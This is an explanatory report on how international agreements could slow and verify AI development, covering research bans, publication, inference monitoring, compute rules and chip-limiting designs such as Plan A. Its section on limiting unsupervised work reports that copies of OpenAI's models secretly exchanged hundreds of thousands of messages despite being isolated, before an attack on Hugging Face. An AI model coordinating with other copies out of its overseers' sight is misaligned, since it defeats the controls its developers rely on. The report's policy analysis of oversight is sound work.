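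Under the draft, a company could keep offering its existing models to customers, and it would naturally look for cheaper ways to run them. But the draft's ban on algorithmic progress also covers better inference methods, so an engineer who made a service cheaper to run might be breaking the law.

One commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario, in which regulation slows algorithmic progress, imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. In this example, academics begin to suspect that the model is also more capable, though ordinary tests do not show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints, and by the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique.

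The commenter concluded that regulators could not slow progress more than about twofold, and that the countries and companies most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. The twofold figure is a guess, but the example shows why better data is a difficult case, since a company can describe the same change as making its product safer or more pleasant. MIRI's draft would avoid only part of the problem, because a company could still use such a technique in runs too small to need approval.

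Vague rules also make abuse easier. Scher warns that a government could use research monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. This risk is much higher for searches, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers than for whistleblower channels, where it is low. Honest mistakes would do harm too. If inspectors watched 50,000 people and wrongly suspected 1 per cent of them each year, 500 innocent researchers a year would face an investigation.

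Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, control shared among several states, and openness about how officials use those powers. Their argument depends on superintelligence being a real prospect. Someone who doubts that would see the treaty only as giving each state's agency new powers of surveillance over that state's researchers.

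### Publish new methods or keep them secret

Research that remains legal will still produce better methods, and designers of agreements disagree about who should see them. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could publish banned research. Scher would also have inspectors review controlled research before publication and have companies protect the methods they already hold. If nothing leaked, a covert project could learn from others only what open developers know, which he thinks may be several months behind the frontier. Secrecy would delay a covert project at the start but not stop it from making its own discoveries. Methods are also hard to protect, since many are simple enough for a departing employee to remember.

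AI Futures Project's Plan A would make nearly all AI research public so that outsiders could check companies' claims that their systems are safe. The group also expects companies to race less for discoveries they would have to share.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic argued that publication drives the field. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The critic would allow only vetted researchers to learn advanced methods and would make it a serious crime to pass them on, because this would slow everyone down. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to the limits if governments had the will and could reduce that harm.

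Other commenters disputed the claim that publication would discourage racing, arguing that a company that discovers a method still gains from being first to use it. The host of a podcast about the plan reported that one of the plan's authors had accepted that publication can motivate researchers more than secrecy does, and had concluded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators. Another objection was that people could use newly published methods to improve open models already in circulation, perhaps to a dangerous level.

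| Arrangement | Who learns of new methods | What a government could pass to its own covert project |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Reviewers of controlled research, and through them the American and Chinese governments | Reports on controlled research |
| Whole-lab inspection | The company and both governments | Everything its inspectors saw |
| Plan A | Everyone | Everything published |

The draft requires the technical body to share all its information with the United States and China, the two governments most able to run a covert project, so even MIRI's arrangement would not keep controlled research from them. The arrangement's advantage is that the body should have less useful research to share, because the most useful research would be illegal.

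Secrecy therefore suits an agreement that stops frontier research. If research continues, the case for publication is stronger because outsiders would have new systems to assess, but publication would also speed up a covert project. AI Futures Project's ten-year estimate for such a project is plausible only if few useful methods leak.

### When the researchers are AI systems

Interviews, job tracking and offers of asylum depend on people doing the research, so AI systems that could do it would weaken all three. A project that replaced most of its staff with AI might need only five people who knew its purpose. If each had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the annual risk of exposure would be about 5 per cent. A skills shortage would no longer limit the number of projects either, since anyone with a copy of the model and enough chips could run more AI researchers.

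According to Scher, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people, so inspectors at a declared site could in principle screen everything the systems wrote. This would not help with chips that inspectors had not found.

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before such systems existed, and in August 2025 they judged that current models did not obviously qualify. Their draft mainly restricts training, and they say that controlling inference too would take more invasive measures. A year later, according to Anthropic's own index, its models led 26 per cent of the company's model research.

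If governments act too late for that plan, they could still try to stop capable models from spreading. Scher doubts that companies can protect a model's weights from a determined state. He expects that once a covert project has a copy, compute will be the only input it still needs.

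## Can the compute that runs AI researchers be monitored?

If compute is the only input a covert project still needs, inspectors at least know how to count it. An AI researcher works by generating text, such as plans, code and comments on results, and this inference runs on chips. By metering a site's inference, inspectors would also learn how much research labour the site could have used. Chip use was a worse measure of human research, because a person can think for a month without a chip. Rules on chips would therefore cover automated researchers, provided that inspectors could tell research from everything else the chips do.

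### How many AI researchers a cluster can run

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the online forum LessWrong, estimates the number of AI workers by dividing the available compute by the compute that each one needs. The same division works with tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes:

N = K × q / s

N is the number of AI researchers running at once and K is the number of chips. Each chip generates q tokens a second, and each researcher needs s tokens a second.

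A value for q comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which models how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. Epoch AI adjusted its speed model to match 111 real test runs. Speed depends heavily on how much text Kimi K2.6 has to keep in view, because it must look back over that text to produce each new token. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 6 billion tokens a second, or about 1,800 per chip, if each request held 25,000 tokens, about the average for a coding agent. With 128,000 tokens, which is closer to a long working session, the total falls to 500 million a second, or about 150 per chip.

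Epoch AI uses 35 tokens a second for s, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 powered 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt data centre would have about 920,000 H100-equivalents, or 370,000 Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The small cluster in the table has 360 chips, which fill five racks and draw about one megawatt.

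| Chips | Tokens in view | Tokens generated per second | Agents at 35 tokens a second | Human working days of output per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370,000 (one gigawatt) | 25,000 | 650 million | 19 million | 7 million to 70 million |
| 370,000 (one gigawatt) | 128,000 | 54 million | 1.5 million | 580,000 to 5.8 million |
| 360 (one megawatt) | 25,000 | 640,000 | 18,000 | 6,900 to 69,000 |
| 360 (one megawatt) | 128,000 | 53,000 | 1,500 | 570 to 5,700 |

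The last column uses a conversion from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day corresponds to between 800,000 and 8 million tokens. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that AI could already perform, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate implies about 1,100 tokens a second for each Blackwell-sized chip, which is between the two figures used here.

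The table is not a count of research staff. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and a model good enough to do research unaided may be larger and slower. Epoch AI also treats every request as new, although an agent's requests usually repeat text that the chip has already processed, so the counts for long sessions may be too low. In another essay, *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI points out that research may not divide easily among many workers. A million copies could then achieve much less than their number suggests, although each copy could also become more intelligent over time.

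A cluster with 360 chips could still produce the written output of hundreds of people at the very least, and possibly of more people than the whole field employs. The companies that build the leading models employ about 10,000 people in total, by Epoch AI's rough count, and not all of them are researchers. Such a cluster would also be far too small for satellite analysts to look for.

### More researchers from the same chips

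These counts already include the gain from a software improvement called speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Checking them takes less time than generating them one by one. Epoch AI estimates that the method raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 on the same hardware. Without it, the 360 chips would run between 9,000 and 11,000 agents with 25,000 tokens in context, instead of 18,000.

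Tadepalli estimated that AI of a fixed ability became about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year. If that continued, inspectors who wanted to hold the small cluster at 18,000 agents would have to cut it from 360 chips to 144 after one year, 58 after two and 23 after three. A fixed limit on the compute that runs AI researchers therefore weakens over time, as a limit on training does.

Inspectors can measure q just by running the operator's model on a few chips and counting the tokens, whereas measuring how much training methods have improved would require training a model again. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a public benchmark of this kind, which measures the output of many agents working at the same time, per chip and per megawatt. With such a figure for each model at a site, inspectors could convert the site's power use into a maximum number of agents, and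 update that limit whenever they repeated the test.

Token counts would still miss some gains. If a new model needed a tenth of the tokens to solve the same problem, each agent would do ten times the work with no change in the token count.

### Why "only inference" no longer settles the matter

Most verification designs are meant to distinguish training from inference. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, most monitored chips would be running existing models for customers, which is legal, and inspectors would check that they were doing nothing else.

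Telling training from inference looks feasible in an ordinary data centre. IFP explains that thousands of chips training one model work in step and draw power in large, simultaneous peaks, while inference tends to draw less power and more evenly. Early evidence suggests that using power and activity records to tell the two apart may be trivial if the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Nobody knows whether this would still work if the operator disguised one as the other. MIRI prefers chips that can only do inference. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but a determined state might be able to train on them anyway, so MIRI thinks designers would have to build in the restriction.

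Two developments have made the distinction between training and inference less useful. An AI system that does research is doing inference, even if it is designing the next training method. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction, because producing the attempts that a model learns from is ordinary inference, and only the later adjustment of the weights is training. These two steps can happen in different buildings, so an operator could truthfully report that a data centre had done only inference, even if it had produced most of the material for a training run.

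AI companies also use the same chips for research and for serving their products. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. An inspector who confirmed that a site ran only finished models would not know whether those models were serving customers or doing the company's own AI research.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the limits in eight published proposals. Its table lists limits on training, post-training and chip speed, but none on inference. Four of the proposals give numbers. Only the limits on speed would restrict AI researchers, since they apply whatever the chips are doing. The stricter of two outright bans on speed, in a proposal by Miotti, is set at 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s. That is enough to run 17,000 to 200,000 agents, by the method used in the table above.

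Inference may also be dangerous when it isn't used for AI research. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that a model may become more capable when it has more compute to think with, and that this alone might require governments to monitor inference. If reaching dangerous capabilities this way took a lot of compute, however, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

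A ban on training would still slow automated researchers, because they could write code on chips that only do inference but could not test new training methods there. How much it would slow them depends on how far extra labour can make up for missing experiments, which remains unresolved.

### Four rules for research inference

Designers have suggested several ways to limit AI research without switching off the chips.

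| Rule | What inspectors must establish | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the share of compute used for internal research | Which work serves outside customers, and that none of it returns as training material | Auditors and company records; no tamper-proof meter |
| Classify the content of inference | That a classifier saw everything and recognised research | Companies' own classifiers; no proof of full coverage |
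| Run only approved models | Which model each chip runs, and what that model can do | Pilot systems on a few racks |
| Limit unsupervised work | How long agents worked, and whether a person really reviewed the result | Activity logs; no test of the quality of review |

The most detailed plan for capping internal research is in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation from August 2026. Each leading company would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research. That would leave about 5 per cent for making AI more capable, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.

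Safety research and capability research overlap so much that a regulator could rarely tell them apart, so a company would have to publish the code and results from its safety share of compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5 per cent, in case companies used all of it to advance capability, and raise it once the rules had been shown to work.

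A developer could exploit the customer share for reinforcement learning. An outside firm could buy access to the model, have it attempt thousands of problems, and sell the graded attempts back to the developer. The developer could also train on the records of its ordinary customers. AI Futures Project proposes that companies promise to do neither, and that auditors with a senior employee's access check that they comply. It thinks whistleblowers and harsh penalties might even be enough within one country, but between rival states it would want more robust hardware, such as network taps.

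If OpenAI's 2025 compute were divided this way, the share for research would fall from about 50 per cent to 5 per cent. AI Futures Project earlier estimated that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold. But it also assumes that the published safety work would help capability as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. The cut would then effectively be fivefold, and scaling the earlier estimate to match gives a slowdown of about 3.5 times.

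A cap on the share also doesn't stop total compute from growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, 5 per cent of the company's chips would equal its entire 2025 research stock in about 20 months. If its models also became 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, that 5 per cent could support as many AI researchers after one year as the whole research stock could have in 2025. Regulators would have to limit the total number of chips as well, or keep lowering the cap.

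Another drawback, according to AI Futures Project, is that a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, when the time is worth least. If an international agreement collapsed, a government could also move all the chips serving customers to research at once.

**Classifying content.** Scher proposes that classifiers scan everything that passes through monitored chips, including user requests, model answers and tool use, and flag forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so he expects little difficulty adding AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign inspector that the classifier had seen every request would be much harder, and users or models might disguise what they were doing.

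The volume of answers would be a problem even if nobody cheated. The one-gigawatt site would produce between about 5 billion and 56 billion answers a day if each were 1,000 tokens long. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a million would raise between 4,700 and 56,000 false alarms a day. AI would have to handle most of those too, and Scher would bring in people only when needed.

AI research also looks much like other programming. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise it "with some iteration", but it is considering a company subject to its own government's law, while Scher's doubts concern a state that may be trying to defeat the classifier.

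**Approved models.** If the chips could run only models that were unable to do the forbidden research, inspectors would not have to read anything. Scher considers a list of banned models and a list of permitted ones, and leans towards the permitted list because nobody can reliably rule out that a model missing from the banned list is capable of research. Developers could try to remove a model's research ability by filtering its training data, making it forget relevant knowledge, or training it to refuse, but all of these methods currently have serious weaknesses.

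A chip would then have to prove which model it was running. The nearest precedent is software meant to stop people copying films and games, and Scher says it has a poor record. IFP points to cryptographic proofs that can show that a given model produced a given answer without revealing anything else, but these proofs take far too much extra computing for everyday use. An earlier prize competition made similar proofs 2.3 to 11.3 times as fast on average, depending on the category, and up to 150 times as fast in one case.

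Some of the equipment is now in trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, in which devices copy network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so that inspectors can recompute samples of the work. Such a system might check a company's claim that it uses a particular model, one that has passed agreed tests, for its internal research. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to break the equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures.

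AI Futures Project describes a softer version of the rule, in which companies could use AI in their research, but only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. If the time horizon that METR measures doubles every 131 days, as it did from 2023 to 2025, a nine-month-old model can manage tasks about a quarter as long as the newest one can. The rule would restrict companies most if progress became very fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be much less capable than the newest one. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely would therefore have little reason to oppose it. Auditors would still have to decide which activities count as AI research, and the company could keep finding ways to run more copies of the old model on the same compute.

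**Limits on unsupervised work.** This rule has the least developed design of the four. IFP proposes that official guidelines set the level of human oversight for automated research and that companies disclose how often people review each type of task. Company logs could show how long an agent ran and when someone approved its work, but no instrument can show whether that person understood the work.

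The amount of work a limit in hours allows would also depend on how fast the agent runs. At 35 tokens a second, an agent generates about a million tokens in eight hours, which is between one and ten hours of human work by the METR figures. But operators can choose that speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that grouping many users together gets more tokens from each chip, while serving fewer users gets each of them an answer sooner. An operator could therefore run fewer, faster agents and get much more work from each agent between reviews. A limit in tokens would prevent this, but a better model could still do more work within the same limit.

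The rule is attractive because the number of available people would again limit how much AI research a company could do. Suppose someone must spend five minutes reviewing each agent after every eight hours of work. The 360-chip cluster would need between about 50 and 560 full-time reviewers, depending on how many agents it ran, and eight times as many if the reviews were hourly. If better software doubled the number of agents, the cluster would need twice as many reviewers. The need for reviewers would slow a declared company considerably, and a project with so many staff would be harder to keep secret.

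The rule would have to cover groups of agents as well as individuals. IFP describes how copies of OpenAI's models found ways to exchange hundreds of thousands of messages before the attack on Hugging Face, though the company believed it had isolated them from each other. A timer on each copy would not have shown that they were working together.

All four rules apply only to chips that inspectors have found. Scher regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, because inference needs relatively few chips. MIRI's draft does not require clusters of up to 16 H100s to be declared. At the rates used above, 16 H100s could run between 30 and 320 agents. The true figures may be lower, because such a small cluster would probably be less efficient than a full rack.

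### When to redirect the compute

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP's August report, written in response, calls "pace" vague and proposes a two-part definition. Officials would first specify which automated research activities were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safer uses, such as serving customers or preparing society for the effects of AI.

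IFP gives examples of possible thresholds: a given rate of improvement from one model to the next, an AI system that can efficiently break a widely used form of encryption, an AI system that can design a biological weapon that is cheap to make, and an incident in which a model acting against its developer's intentions causes a certain amount of harm. Crossing a threshold would lead officials to consider the redirection but would not trigger it automatically.

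The report says that automation does not yet justify any of this. IFP thinks the evidence for rapid automation is good, but is much less sure how far automation will speed up AI progress or what dangers would follow. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, write the guidelines in advance, mainly as practice for a sudden jump in capability. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the report, say in a summary, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, partly because governments might regulate badly.

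AI Futures Project would act sooner. It is confident that aggressive limits would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose such limits today, but all would start a moderate trial now to give regulators some experience before they need it.

IFP wrote before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributed most of a nearly twofold speed-up to AI's role in research. The assessment partly answers IFP's doubt about acceleration, but only for one company. It provides little evidence about whether the acceleration is dangerous, which IFP also requires. IFP's version of pacing would also allow much faster progress than today's, so a speed-up of this size might not cross its thresholds.

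Redirecting compute to customers is easier to accept than a pause because the chips keep earning money. But verifying it takes the same evidence as verifying a cap on internal research, since an inspector would have to know that the compute was actually serving customers. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough domestically. For an agreement with China, it warns that without better tools governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, and pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

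IFP proposes a contest to find out which tools work. Teams would run real AI workloads on clusters of less than a megawatt, under mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. One suggested rule would allow only inference. Another, much harder to verify, would allow reinforcement learning only if it aimed to make a model safer, and IFP concedes that verifying this may be impossible even in principle.

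## Should an agreement limit chips, algorithms or both?

A rule on how companies use their chips doesn't limit how many chips they have. More chips and better algorithms both advance AI, so governments can slow it by limiting either one. Proposals differ on what to limit. AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the stock of chips grow very fast while regulators held back algorithmic progress. Some of its critics would freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. MIRI's draft treaty would stop progress in both, and several commenters on Plan A would destroy most of the chips and the factories that make them.

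### Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of Plan A on 9 July. Plan A's six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Both worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. The AI Futures Project offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In Plan A, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

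The deal starts with chips. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. They would trace the chips already in use and move almost all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other side could inspect. New chips would go there too. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the first batch of equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

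Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models and selling access to them, under a capability ceiling that both governments raised together. Other countries could join in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth the models produced.

In the scenario, governments let companies resume scaling in January 2030, once they are confident in their protections against model theft. The world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, according to a supplement to the plan quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan is for most of the improvement in AI models to come from this extra compute.

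Under the proposal, governments would slow algorithmic progress. Companies could still do research, but they would have to publish their methods, and a joint body called the Consortium would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. The proposal allows for some progress to continue, because research on making AI safe produces it as a side effect.

Plan A would not go even slower because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, arms agreements often fail. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If the parties merely waited, the agreement would probably collapse before they gained anything from it. Plan A would therefore use the extra chips to run enormous numbers of AI systems as able as top human experts, and have many of them work on making more advanced AI safe.

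### Why its authors want progress to come from chips

The main reason, which one author gave in a discussion of AI Futures Project's open questions, is that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. In the scenario, the visible developers start with about 200 times as many research chips as the covert project. If the visible stock grew a hundredfold by 2033, the ratio would be 20,000 to one, even if every method leaked.

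Another reason is that scaling with chips may be safer. A very large model can gain ability from its size while still writing out its reasoning in words that people can read. Better algorithms might instead produce smaller models that reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read. Forethought's essay criticizes the plan but accepts that this is a big advantage of scaling with chips.

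Plan A needs regulators to hold algorithms back while compute grows a hundredfold, and the extra compute makes it easier to find new methods, especially those that help only in large runs. AI Futures Project lists as an open question how much a limit on large experiments would slow software progress. If it would not slow progress enough, the group says, governments might have to limit total compute instead. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts the premise and would expect superintelligence within a few years of millions of expert-level AI systems being put to work, whatever the plan intended.

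### What happens to the chips if the deal collapses

Tom Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's estimates of a software intelligence explosion, raised a different problem while Plan A was still a draft. His *dry tinder* essay compares the parties to people who stop a fire at their city's gates and then spend years filling the streets with flammable material.

A later intelligence explosion would be faster mainly because there would be more chips. By the plan's figures, the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year with the compute available in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The group's list of open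 questions gives a factor of six rather than five, which would make both times shorter.

The methods that the Consortium had forbidden would also accumulate. Everyone could read them, so a government that broke the agreement could start using them all at once. More countries and companies would own enough chips to try this, and each might be tempted to act first for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But suppose the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips for experiments would have prevented an explosion. Plan A would remove the shortage, so a collapse could set off an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting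 estimates of how well labour can replace compute leave this possibility open.

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thought the speeds were impossible because some research steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to produce its result, adding chips won't produce it sooner. This is a good objection to the claim that an explosion could take less than a day, but a weaker one to the general argument, because an explosion that took two months instead of a year would still leave other governments much less time to respond.

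### The threat to destroy the new chips

Plan A anticipates this problem and proposes making the growth reversible. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, the parties would want to return to roughly where they stood when they signed it. Plan A calls the mechanism mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada, where the United States could destroy them. Each side's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. As many chips as each country had owned before the deal would stay in storage, outside the threat.

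Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed a similar deterrent called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Plan A differs by writing the threat into an agreement and choosing sites where the other side could easily carry it out.

Davidson doubts that it would work. A breach might take days to detect, and by then the explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its new models and methods to somewhere safe. The violator might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and prepared to defend its data centres with troops. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces away from the country that hosts its data centres. But if a third power such as Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

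Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the data centres would decide not to. In nuclear deterrence, each side does not attack because the other would retaliate. The same fear would protect a violator under Plan A. If the United States broke the agreement, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own. China would also fall further behind the United States. In Plan A, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent, but if only the stored chips survived, their shares would be 80 and 8 per cent.

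The parties would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Plan A puts the factories and robots in special zones so that they can be destroyed, but by then they would make up most of both economies. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could launch the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy.

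AI Futures Project has conceded part of the argument. In its list of open questions, it cites Davidson's critique, proposes a new scenario that limits compute instead of algorithms, and says such a plan would be easier to enforce than its own.

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up. The plan would bring China close to the American share of compute and give it every published method. If the deal then collapsed and neither side destroyed anything, China would be in a much stronger position than today. But Astral Codex Ten gives the chance to catch up as a reason for China to sign, because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

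### Freezing or destroying the chips

Davidson would instead have governments first ban new data centres and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. He is not sure this is safer, but thinks it keeps more choices open. If software progress proved too dangerous, governments could build more chips, though that would take time. If they started with Plan A and found that they could not reliably detect violations, they would have to destroy chips that were by then hugely valuable.

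A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement calls a similar design "Plan A*" and guesses that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The design's main weakness is that better methods leak to covert projects while the visible developers gain no chips to stay ahead. Davidson proposes better security, a strong preference for algorithms that need large amounts of compute, and software written to run badly on any hardware except the legal developers' own.

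Freezing the stock of chips would not rule out a software-only intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no additional chips. Governments would still have to restrict automated research, as they would under Plan A. But if the restrictions failed, a violator would have far fewer chips to use than under that plan.

Another commenter would have governments dismantle the supply chain by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories, the machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, and the equipment for building those machines. The commenter expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years. A press report quoted in the same discussion gives this estimate some support. According to the report, former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the ultraviolet machines, had built a prototype in China by 2025, but it had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese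 government wanted a machine that could make working chips by 2028.

One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of chips would be worth much more once everyone else had stopped. The commenter answered that a secret AI could do much less harm without large data centres or robot factories to take over.

| Design | Chips | Algorithms | Most serious weakness |
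|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Grow about 10,000-fold by 2040, in audited sites | Regulators slow them; companies publish them | A collapse leaves a very large stock to race with |
| Chip-limiting variant | Frozen, or growing slowly | Improve slowly and supply most of the gains | Leaks help covert projects catch up |
| MIRI's draft | Monitored; no research on better AI chips | Frontier research banned | Needs a research ban that inspectors can barely check |
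| Dismantling | Mostly destroyed | Little compute to develop them with | A small hidden stock becomes very valuable |

Halting AI without limiting chip production could also leave the world worse off. Another participant pointed out that if factories kept expanding and chips kept improving during a long pause, the intelligence explosion that followed would be much faster. MIRI's proposed ban on research into better AI chips would prevent some of that growth in computing power.

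### If algorithms improved tenfold in a year

Suppose that three years after signing, new methods cut the compute needed for any given capability tenfold within a year, far more than the parties had expected. How long would a government that openly broke the agreement then need to reach superintelligence?

Davidson's numbers allow a rough comparison. The comparison assumes that an explosion would take one year on the stock of chips at signing, and that a tenfold increase in either compute or efficiency would make it five times faster. It also assumes that the violator controls the same share of the world's chips in every case.

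| Design | Chips, compared with signing | Time needed before the gain | Time needed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 times as many | 15 days | 3 days |
| Chip-limiting variant, or MIRI's draft with no growth in chips | The same | 1 year | 10 weeks |
| Dismantling nine-tenths of the chips | A tenth | 5 years | 1 year |

The differences between the rows are more reliable than the times themselves. Nobody could train a large new model several times in three days, so the Plan A figure is too short. The chip-limiting variant would do somewhat worse than the table shows, since it would already have allowed three years of software progress. MIRI's draft might do better if it had stopped development earlier, when a violator would have had further to go.

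Under Plan A, inspectors would probably notice a tenfold gain in efficiency quickly, because the company that found the method would have to publish it and models would reach the capability ceiling on about a tenth of the planned compute. The Consortium could compensate by delaying new chips. With compute planned to grow fivefold a year, a delay of about 17 months would put effective compute back on schedule. After 2034, when chip growth is slower, the delay would have to last three to ten years.

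The Consortium could also forbid the method, but then a government that broke the deal would be the only one using it. The other side would have to detect the breach, decide what to do and destroy the data centres within days. A covert project could copy the method too, but this would matter less. With tenfold better methods, 500,000 hidden chips would do the work of 5 million, which is still a small fraction of the visible stock.

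If an agreement limited chips, compute would be flat, so any large improvement in declared models would have to come from software. Test scores are too uncertain to reveal a threefold gain reliably, but a tenfold gain should stand out. Governments could respond by switching off nine-tenths of the chips used for AI research, which would restore the earlier pace without destroying anything. Ten weeks would give them time to inspect suspicious sites and negotiate if the monitoring equipment worked. It might not be enough if they had to rely on staff interviews and documents, since METR took about eleven weeks to assess a single cooperating company.

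The covert project would be the harder problem. At signing, the visible developers had 200 times its research compute. If its methods became ten times better, its disadvantage against that original compute would shrink to 20 times, and the visible developers would have no new chips to restore their lead.

The research ban in MIRI's draft would make a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency much less likely, but also harder to detect. Chip counts and power readings would stay the same, and the work might have taken place on a cluster too small to declare. The first evidence could be a whistleblower or an approved model that scored far better than its size suggested. After such a gain, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 10^25 FLOP when the agreement was signed. The technical body could immediately cut every threshold tenfold, but the cuts would lapse after thirty days unless both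 the United States and China agreed to keep them. To offset the gain, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to one or two.

**Dismantling.** If governments destroyed nine-tenths of the chips, a tenfold software gain would return the world's effective compute to its level on the day of signing. Few declared developers would remain, so inspectors would have little to test, and governments would depend on their intelligence agencies to find an undeclared project. They would have about a year after the gain to find it, the longest of any design. The commenter who proposed dismantling expects they would then bomb the project, since they would already have shown how seriously they took the danger.

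Adding chips therefore protects against a covert project but leaves less time to respond if a major power openly breaks the deal. Early in an agreement, Davidson's order seems safer. Monitoring would be new, nobody would know whether regulators could slow algorithmic progress, and adding chips later would be much easier than destroying them. The case for Plan A would be stronger if inspectors showed that they could detect violations within hours, or if hidden stocks turned out to be larger than expected.

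### Where the politics stands

No government has adopted any of these designs. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance of the plan or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if that happened, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

The industry has moved further than governments towards accepting some kind of slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. IFP's complaint that "pace" is vague applies here too, because a government could pace AI by limiting chips, algorithms or both.

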